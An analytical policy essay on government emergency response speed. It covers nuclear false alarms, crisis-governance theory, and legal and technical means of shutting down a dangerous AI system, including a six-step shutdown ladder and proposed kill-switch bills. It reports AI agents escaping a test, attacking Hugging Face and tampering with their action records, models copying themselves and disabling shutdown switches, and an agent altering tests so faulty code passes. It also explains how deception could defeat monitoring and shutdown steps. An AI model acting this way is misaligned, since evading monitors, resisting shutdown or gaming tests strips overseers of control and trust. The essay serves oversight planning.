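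On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm by putting the digit 2 in messages that should have shown zero missiles. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had instructions to alert the crews on any sign of an attack. He did, and they ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The same thing happened three days later when NORAD tried to reproduce the fault. Strategic Air Command then required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's messages with data sent directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The Air Force accepted a slightly longer decision time in return for fewer false alarms.

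Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was once woken at 3 a.m. with a report of a Soviet attack, and was about to call the President when a colleague called back to say the report was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

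Brown thought these incidents showed that people could be relied on to catch a computer's mistakes. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thought officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. Even a precaution that is easy to reverse can frighten an opponent who sees it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

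The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it had shot down a Korean airliner. Its satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told TIME that he thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50, but he reported the alarm as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

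An analysis by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a specialist blog, argues that Petrov gets too much credit for preventing a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between his post and any decision. Even if all of them had believed the alarm, the most they would have done was issue a preliminary command that made a retaliatory strike possible. Soviet forces would then have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. In TIME's account, Soviet leaders would have fired while the American missiles were still in the air, but the blog says Moscow had no such policy.

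On both sides, then, weak evidence could start engines or send a preliminary command, but launching a weapon required far more confirmation.

### Whether only an executive can act at crisis speed

The missile-warning systems left no role for a legislature, and the American legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2009) think the same is largely true of other emergencies. Their paper *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the responses to the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. It draws on the interwar German jurist Carl Schmitt, who argued that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis.

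One argument is that legislators lack both the information and the motive to prepare for a crisis, because no party gains much from a law about a distant danger. Once the crisis starts, a legislature with hundreds of members, two chambers and many committees can't keep up with events, so the president and government agencies act first, under whatever old laws they can find. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. After the 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration pursued al-Qaeda's money partly under a 1977 law that Congress had written to limit presidents' power to seize property.

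The executive then asks for more power, and Congress grants most of it. Congress authorised military force a week after the 2001 attacks, and within seven weeks it had passed the Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers. Congress changed both bills, as it did the 2008 bank rescue, but all three still gave the executive much more power.

The decision times partly support this argument. The Fed agreed to lend to AIG within a day, while Congress took 18 days to pass TARP. But the Fed could move quickly only because an earlier Congress had given it the power, and the SVB guarantee and the SolarWinds directive also depended on powers Congress had already granted. Legislatures can also be fast when the government controls a majority, as in Ireland, where parliament passed the bank guarantee into law within three days.

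*In Case of Emergency*, by the legal scholar Holmes (2009), disputes the assumption that rules slow people down. Its example is two nurses who rushed in to give Holmes's daughter a blood transfusion while she was in a coma. Despite the urgency, they followed a set procedure for checking the blood, because people in a hurry make mistakes. Holmes concedes that following rules too rigidly can hinder a response, as following the hijacking protocol did in 2001.

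The pandemic gave both sides new evidence. Posner (2020) treated it as a test of theories of crisis government in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) reviewed responses around the world and found that legislatures often supervised the executive or passed new laws, and that regional governments pushed back against national ones. They think the older theory relied too heavily on national security crises. But they argue for sharing power mainly because several institutions together are more likely to produce good measures, meaning ones that suit local preferences, avoid discrimination and expire on time. That does not show that a legislature could have ordered a lockdown as quickly as California's governor did.

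Improvising with old laws has its own drawback. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Philip Wallach, who wrote a book on the legal side of the 2008 rescues, calls the government's approach "adhocracy" because officials never settled on clear principles for whom to help. But *Crisis Lawyering*, The New Rambler's review of the book, notes his point that no all-powerful leader emerged.

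Posner and Vermeule are probably right that an executive can decide faster than a legislature. But giving the executive more power would mostly shorten the time spent deciding, which was rarely the longest delay. The warnings about SVB, Credit Suisse and Covid-19 all reached executive agencies, which also waited to act.

### Why warnings go unheeded

Posner and Vermeule point out that officials and outside experts had long known that al-Qaeda could carry out a devastating attack and that trouble in the mortgage market could cause a financial collapse, but the dangers were so uncertain that elected officials would not spend much on them. They add that this could have been rational, citing a model by Anup Malani and Albert Choi in which governments use crises to tell which calls for action are credible. By the time a disaster makes that clear, some of the harm has already happened.

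Officials can also hear a warning but misjudge what kind of threat it describes. Pasquale (2011), in *Two Crises, One Response*, writes that American officials before 2001 assumed a hijacking would kill at most the people on board. They therefore thought airlines, local police and aviation regulators already had enough reason to prevent one. British officials made a similar mistake in early 2020 when they treated a new coronavirus like influenza.

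False alarms are another reason to hesitate. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, that ignoring a true one costs L, and that acting in time would prevent the whole loss. If p is the probability that the warning is true, acting is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

If the loss would be £1 billion and the response costs £100 million, officials should act once the warning is more than 10% likely to be true. If the response costs only £1 million, a probability above 0.1% is enough. So Taiwan could sensibly start health checks after a report of 27 cases, while a government whose only plan was a lockdown had reason to wait for better evidence.

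Officials may not weigh a false alarm against a delay this way, because a false alarm can hurt them more than a delay would. Local leaders around Chernobyl risked punishment for a false alarm, while residents would bear most of the harm from waiting.

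## What means exist for shutting down an advanced AI system

Officials who are unsure whether an AI system is dangerous would want a way to stop it without causing much disruption. A kill switch for AI is any mechanism that rapidly stops or restricts a running system. It can work on the model, the network, the data centre or the power supply, and private companies control nearly all of these. As of early December 2026, no US law specifically lets officials order the shutdown of an AI system that has escaped human control, though several proposals would allow it.

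### Where a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It consists mainly of its weights, which a company stores as files and loads onto specialised chips in a data centre. A customer's request goes over the internet to one of many running copies, which sends back an answer. An AI agent also needs a *harness*, the software that turns the model's answers into actions such as running a command or sending an email. The harness may run on a different computer from the model, sometimes the customer's own.

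Several kinds of company can interrupt this process:

- The developer controls customers' accounts and its own copies of the weights, so it can withdraw a model from everyone it serves.
- The cloud provider rents out the chips and can close the account that uses them.
- The data-centre operator runs the building and can switch off the machines inside. In a *colocation* centre, many firms keep their machines in one building.
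- Network carriers connect the building to the internet.
- The electric utility supplies power from the grid.

One company may fill several of these roles. A developer controls only the copies it runs itself, so it may be unable to stop a copy that it has licensed to another firm or that someone has stolen.

The copies can also be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Brown University Climate Solutions Lab, 2026). The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

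### Narrow and broad interventions

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares kill switches for AI to these systems. A refinery's designers know what each valve does and who can close it, but in an AI incident, officials may have to find out what each means of shutdown does, and who can use it, while the harm continues.

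Interventions at every level can be narrow or broad. A network carrier can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader interventions usually do more damage to people uninvolved in the incident.

The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account without affecting other customers. If an agent has left its test environment without its operator knowing, nobody may know which account or machine to block, so stopping it could take broad interventions by several companies.

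Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would need to find out before giving an order. They would have to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the intervention had worked, because a company could report that it had shut a system down while a copy was still running.

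### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder of six steps, ending with the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
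| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection may be enough |
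| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers abroad |

The June 2026 order against Anthropic needed only the third step, because the company controlled every copy its customers used. OpenAI also used that step in July, when it shut down the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the first two steps had already shown weaknesses. AI agents in tests have obtained accounts and credentials their operators didn't know about, and there are signs they may be able to evade monitoring.

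Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps fail. The paper gives four ways this could happen: the developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or the people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control.

A capable AI system could bring about all four, for example by deceiving the staff who would otherwise shut it down. This makes the ladder less safe than its six steps suggest. Suppose that each of the first three steps has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand cases:

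0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if the same deception defeats all three, the chance could be as high as one in ten. These numbers are invented to illustrate why adding another step may help less than preventing one cause from defeating several steps.

In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a colocation centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false records. The model's developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's copy. The example doesn't involve a superintelligence or stolen weights.

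### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut off an escaped AI system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the machines. Backup power could then keep the system running, as it did at data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Ordering a utility to cut the power would therefore not reliably stop the system.

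The law is another obstacle, because Congress wrote the best-known emergency power over the grid, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to keep electricity flowing. The Michigan Law Review article *The President and the Power Grid* explains that the section lets the Energy Department order "temporary" connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency. Using it to cut off a customer would invite a legal challenge.

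If the companies did not cooperate, the most realistic option would be to ask a court to order a shutdown. A court order could force an unwilling data-centre operator to comply, but getting one would take time. An order to the operator would work better than one to the electric utility, because the operator can also turn off the backup power.

The finding covers only systems running in the United States and only what officials could legally do. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. But cutting the power would achieve little against an agent that could move to other machines faster than people could find it. A power cut is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known hardware whose operator will not or cannot stop it. This is a narrow set of cases, but the example of the mid-sized firm shows that it is plausible.

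### What governments can order now

Other American emergency powers fit the problem badly. Export controls worked within hours in June, but they would not stop a company's American staff from running a model internally. The 1977 law used to freeze Russia's reserves covers only threats that come in substantial part from abroad, and an American company's own system might not qualify. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, could order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a dangerous AI product, but it could not order private companies to do so. Colgan and colleagues describe the powers available for forcing network companies to cut off a data centre as ill-suited, untested, or both.

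The European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

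This power mainly covers the European market, so a company could withdraw its model from Europe and keep running it in California. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have used it to stop OpenAI's July test. The procedure is better suited to a months-long investigation than to an emergency. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still preparing to open formal investigations.

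China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, now mentions AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. It is a general disaster framework, not a procedure for stopping a particular model. But the Chinese government has much more control over networks than the American government does. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on communications in a chosen area during a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet. In 2009, before that law existed, the authorities cut the Xinjiang region off from most of the internet for about ten months. China could therefore probably carry out the fifth step of the ladder faster than the United States, although cutting off a whole region is a very broad intervention.

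### What American lawmakers have proposed

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the attack. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, put forward a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. On 19 November three House members published an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and California has its own plan.

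| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Trigger | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | No known vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | The company's own judgement | None needed, as the government gives no order | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
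| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" | Not specified in the published summaries | Outline only |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | Not specified in the published summaries | Needs a new state law |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through CISA after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

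- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

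None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence, which answers part of CSET's question about verification.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

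The bill would cut decision time by giving one official standing authority, but it would do less to reduce the warning delay. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning about it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted four days. The bill would also give CISA 90 days to write the rule requiring companies to build kill switches, but CISA has spent more than four years on its rule for reporting cyber incidents.

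A bill from Senator Kennedy, a Republican, would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but left companies to decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

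Other senators were negotiating a wider bill that month. Their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety rules, including a kill switch. This revived part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself let the state shut anything down, but it led to recommendations on 18 November. These would limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

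Companies would also have to show that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The shorter deadline may matter as much as the shutdown power, because the delay in warning was the longest part of most past emergencies. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

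Current bills in the US Congress will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Representative Ted Lieu, who has just joined the House Democratic leadership, wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

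### Triggers that are too vague or too late

Frazier warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of California's term "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger". Officials would still have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough to meet either standard.

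The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific, but its threshold of ten deaths or $100 million would be met only after the harm had occurred. Its loss-of-control trigger could come earlier, but it is very broad. It covers any AI pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, which includes a coding agent that alters a test so that its faulty program passes, even though that is not a national emergency. The bill does require an order to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could not reasonably shut down a whole model over one bad program.

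The exception for testing is harder to defend. DW, the German broadcaster, observed that a kill switch would not stop a product still in testing, such as the OpenAI model involved in the July attack. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet, because the bill describes red-teaming, its main example of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue the opposite, and officials would have to settle this before giving an order. The bill also applies to companies that offer the system to others, so it is unclear whether it would cover an unreleased prototype.

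Lawmakers could solve some of this with measurable triggers, like the falls in share prices that halt trading on stock exchanges. One possible trigger is an AI agent connecting to the internet from a test environment meant to be sealed. But exchanges took decades and made several mistakes before they found good thresholds, and regulators have much less experience with AI. A cautious approach would use the clearest triggers to start the mildest measures automatically, such as slowing a model down or suspending some accounts, and leave full shutdown to a human decision.

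### Political abuse

A government could also use a kill switch to punish a company it dislikes. The June order gives this concern some weight, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and has never published its evidence. An administration can also interpret "emergency" very broadly before a court stops it. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to order a Michigan power plant to keep running, although state and federal regulators had found that the plant was not needed.

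Kennedy's bill avoids this danger by leaving the switch with the companies, but it would not help if a company refused to use the switch. Lawmakers who support the AI Kill Switch Act cite the July attack as evidence that safety planning cannot depend on developers' voluntary commitments alone, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Their bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a report explaining each order and lets the company appeal, but it sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for an order. An unjustified shutdown could last for weeks, and the company could lose many of its customers even if it eventually won.

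If a court had to review a shutdown order within 24 hours, as the Dodd-Frank Act requires for failing financial companies, the review would delay the shutdown by at most a day, or not at all if the order stayed in force while the judge considered it. Officials would need better evidence to extend the shutdown if the order expired automatically on a set date.

### Harm to people who depend on the model

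When Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He objected to how many products the rule would cover, a problem the AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids through its high thresholds. But shutting down one large model would also disable the many products built on it, including some in hospitals and banks. The disruption would probably be worse than in June, when the model had been on sale for only three days.

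The AI Kill Switch Act directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. CISA could require companies to prepare to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move essential services to an earlier version. The last option would probably help most, as long as the earlier version did not have the same fault, but the model's users would also have to prepare for it. Bureau of AI advises companies that rely on another firm's model to find out in advance what would stop working if a government shut that model down.

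A hospital that could switch to an older model within minutes would also lose little if a shutdown proved unnecessary, so officials would have less reason to hesitate before ordering one.

### Copies elsewhere and systems that resist

Many people doubt that a kill switch would work when it was most needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that people have caught models trying to resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. These attempts don't show that a model would succeed, and a company can test its switch before release. But a switch that works on today's models may not work on more capable ones, so the company would have to keep testing it.

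Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. OpenAI's agents did take over part of the company's cloud systems in July, but OpenAI could still shut down its prototype, so Gates's description fits what is publicly known. That is a weak reason to wait, however, because laws and technical rules can take years to prepare, and a switch will come too late if companies start building it after a system has become able to resist. Monitoring is also the first step of the ladder, and it protects people only if someone can act on the results.

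An AI system is hardest to shut down when a copy is running on machines that the developer does not control. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would bind only a covered company. The mid-sized firm in the example by Colgan and colleagues would probably earn too little to be covered, and the developer could not stop the agent. The bill gives officials no general power to instruct the data-centre operator, the network carriers or the utility. This gap fits Colgan and colleagues' criticism that current proposals concentrate on who decides to stop a system and include too little on how to carry out the decision.

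Forcing an unwilling company to comply would also take time. The bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's qualifying revenue at the smallest company covered, but a month of fines would be less than a thousandth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June. The government could instead sue in federal court, and even under the bill it would end up doing so if a company were determined to resist.

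Lawmakers could close part of this gap by extending the emergency power to cloud providers and data-centre operators, and by requiring them to keep a contact on duty who can act on an order. Officials could then order a shutdown of the mid-sized firm's machines once they had found them. American officials would still need another government's cooperation to stop copies abroad.

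## Would the conditions for fast action hold during a months-long AI takeoff?

The 2008 loan to AIG took effect within a week of the company's warning. A government that moved that quickly in a six-month AI takeoff would still have almost all of the takeoff ahead of it. But the conditions that helped officials act fast in the past might not hold during a takeoff, and several would probably weaken as it went on.

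| Condition | At the start of a takeoff | After several months |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Probably none | More likely, but perhaps too late to be useful |
| Agreed trigger | None exists yet | None, unless officials set one beforehand |
| Ready lever | The developer can stop its own copies | Weaker if copies have spread or the system resists |
| Single decision-maker | Possible within one country | Harder once several countries have such systems |
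| Few parties to instruct | A handful of companies | More companies, cloud providers and governments |
| Low cost of a mistaken stop | Fairly low for research inside a company | High once hospitals and banks depend on the system |
| Public consent | Uncertain | Depends on the harm and on how much people rely on AI |

These are judgements, since no takeoff has happened.

### What outsiders could see

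In most past emergencies, officials accepted the danger once the harm was visible. The first weeks of a takeoff might cause no visible harm, because AI systems would be doing research inside the company that built them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could take over much of the research without anyone outside noticing, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

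Forecasters disagree about how hidden a takeoff would be, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions. People who expect a gradual takeoff think weaker AI systems will transform the world first, which would give everyone some warning. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think the acceleration could happen inside laboratories before the systems have much effect on the economy.

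So far, AI companies have disclosed some of what is happening inside them. Anthropic voluntarily reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either do not properly cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report.

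An accident could also reveal a takeoff. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More capable agents might succeed in tampering, which would delay detection.

### Agreeing on a trigger

Governments could act on a trigger agreed in advance, as stock exchanges do, instead of waiting for visible harm, but they have not set one for AI. Somani and colleagues found that the evidence any trigger would use comes mostly from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

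The most developed proposal for early indicators comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They chose seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own;
- manipulating people;
- deceiving people;
- avoiding shutdown or correction;
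- acquiring resources without permission;
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation;
- drifting gradually away from its intended behaviour.

They then defined warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and a consistent pattern across different uses raises it to 3. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment, or three or more indicators in one case. At level 5, controls have failed and corrective measures do not work.

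The scale would give officials a common vocabulary, but people could still disagree about which level an incident had reached. The Hugging Face attack combined unauthorised access, concealment and real harm, which suggests level 4, but it began in a test, so a company could argue that it belonged at level 1. The paper left concrete countermeasures to later publications, so reaching a level would not by itself oblige anyone to act.

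A takeoff needs a different trigger, because AI research could accelerate without any misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. A government could set a threshold for either measure and, for example, inspect any company whose AI does more than half of its research. Nobody knows the right threshold, and companies might dispute how to count contributions.

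Faster reporting would also help. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, after which an agency could coordinate emergency containment. Before releasing a model, a company would have to write down its argument that the model is safe for national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The proposal draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. However, it covers only publicly released models, so it could miss a takeoff inside an AI lab.

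### Who would have to act, and at what cost

A takeoff would probably begin in very few places. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Officials might then need to instruct only one developer, as they did in June 2026. That advantage would shrink as other companies caught up or copies of the AI spread to machines the developer did not control. A more capable system might also resist being switched off.

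A single decision-maker is easier to arrange within a country than between countries. The US Commerce Department acted alone in June, though it used a law written for exports. No single official could order a stop in both the United States and China. A government might also hesitate to stop first, because a rival that continued could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one.

The harm done by a mistaken stop depends on what officials have to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the options by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More severe ones cut off networks and computing power, and the most extreme shut down the power supply and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Early in a takeoff, pausing a company's internal research might be enough. That would set the company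 back and might delay useful discoveries, but it would not interrupt hospital services. If officials waited until the system had spread, they might have only the severe options left.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order severe measures if they knew the country could withstand them. That makes food stocks, medicine supplies and backup power part of preparing for AI emergencies. They would also help in other disasters, but a country could not put most of them in place during a six-month takeoff.

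Pausing one company's research would require only that company's cooperation, whereas pandemic lockdowns required the public's. Elected leaders would still need enough public support to keep a profitable industry stopped for weeks when no obvious disaster had occurred. That support might exist, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes growing public anxiety about AI agents, but it could fade quickly if people lost tools they used at work.

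### Past delays inside a six-month takeoff

If a takeoff lasts six months and the first credible warning arrives on the first day, it is easy to work out how much of the takeoff would pass during a delay as long as past ones. But how much the AI system would change in that time depends on how fast its capability grows.

One measure of capability is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in its original data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates from METR's newer data that the horizon has grown tenfold each year since 2024, doubling about every 3.6 months.

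Even at the faster rate, the time horizon would only triple in six months, which is too slow for a takeoff, so the main example assumes that it doubles every month. In a more extreme example, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research. A year's progress would then take about five weeks, and the time horizon would double every 11 days.

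With the formula used earlier for infections, capability grows during a delay by:

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)

| Past delay | Share of the six months left | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every month | Growth, doubling every 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to AIG, 5 days | 97% | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Britain's first lockdown, 54 days | 70% | 1.4 times | 3.4 times | 30 times |
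| SolarWinds, about 9 months | None | 3.2 times | 64 times | About 100,000 times |

The SolarWinds figures stop at six months, when the takeoff would be over. Nearly all of that delay came before anyone detected the attack, whereas the other two delays are measured from the first credible warning.

The result depends most on when the warning arrives. If it came three months into the takeoff, a response as slow as Britain's would leave about five weeks instead of four months. If nobody noticed for nine months, even an instant decision would be too late.

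The table assumes that governments could use the full six months, but a shutdown might stop working well before then if the system learned to evade it or copies escaped. If that happened after two months, a response as fast as Britain's would come only a week beforehand.

The table also assumes that capability doubles at a steady rate, but in a takeoff each doubling might take less time than the last. If the first doubling took 1.8 months and each later one took 0.7 times as long as the one before, capability would double only about once during a 54-day delay at the start. It would double five times in the first five months, and in theory without limit in the sixth. Early delays would then do less harm than the table suggests, but a delay of a few weeks near the end could be disastrous.

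The growth figures are rough. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it found that the trend depended somewhat on its choice of tasks. A longer time horizon also does not directly mean more danger. The figure of 100,000 is far outside any data, and practical limits could prevent such growth, since training a leading model can take three months or more. The share of time left does not depend on any of this, and it shows that governments could manage a delay of days but not one of many months.

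### Why six months might be enough

The record gives some reason for optimism. Past governments usually decided what to do within four days of accepting that they had an emergency. Six months would be long enough for that, and for officials to try again if their first order failed.

Smaller accidents could prepare governments before the takeoff began. People who work on AI safety call these *warning shots*, meaning public displays of dangerous AI behaviour that stop short of catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that early writers on the subject often assumed there would be no useful ones, but that this assumption is weaker now because AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven and a takeoff may be slow. According to the essay, almost nobody is planning how to use a warning shot.

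Governments have learned from warnings, as Taiwan did from SARS. They have also acted before a disaster could happen. They repaired computers ahead of the year 2000, and the United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

The optimistic argument is weakest on the period before officials accept the danger, which was the longest delay in most past cases. Experience also helps most when the next emergency resembles the last, but an AI system during a takeoff might fail in ways no earlier system had.

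### Why warnings might change little

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects warning shots to accomplish little. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he describes urging people who worried about AI to practise by pushing for a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Covid-19 had killed many people and cost trillions of dollars, and the research had few defenders with money at stake. Despite what Soares calls "valiant effort", the campaigners achieved almost nothing. He thinks restricting AI should be much harder, because enormous commercial interests favour building it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

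Soares has some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers will be more senior by the next crisis. But Soares doubts that such advisers have much influence, and wants evidence that they would be more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

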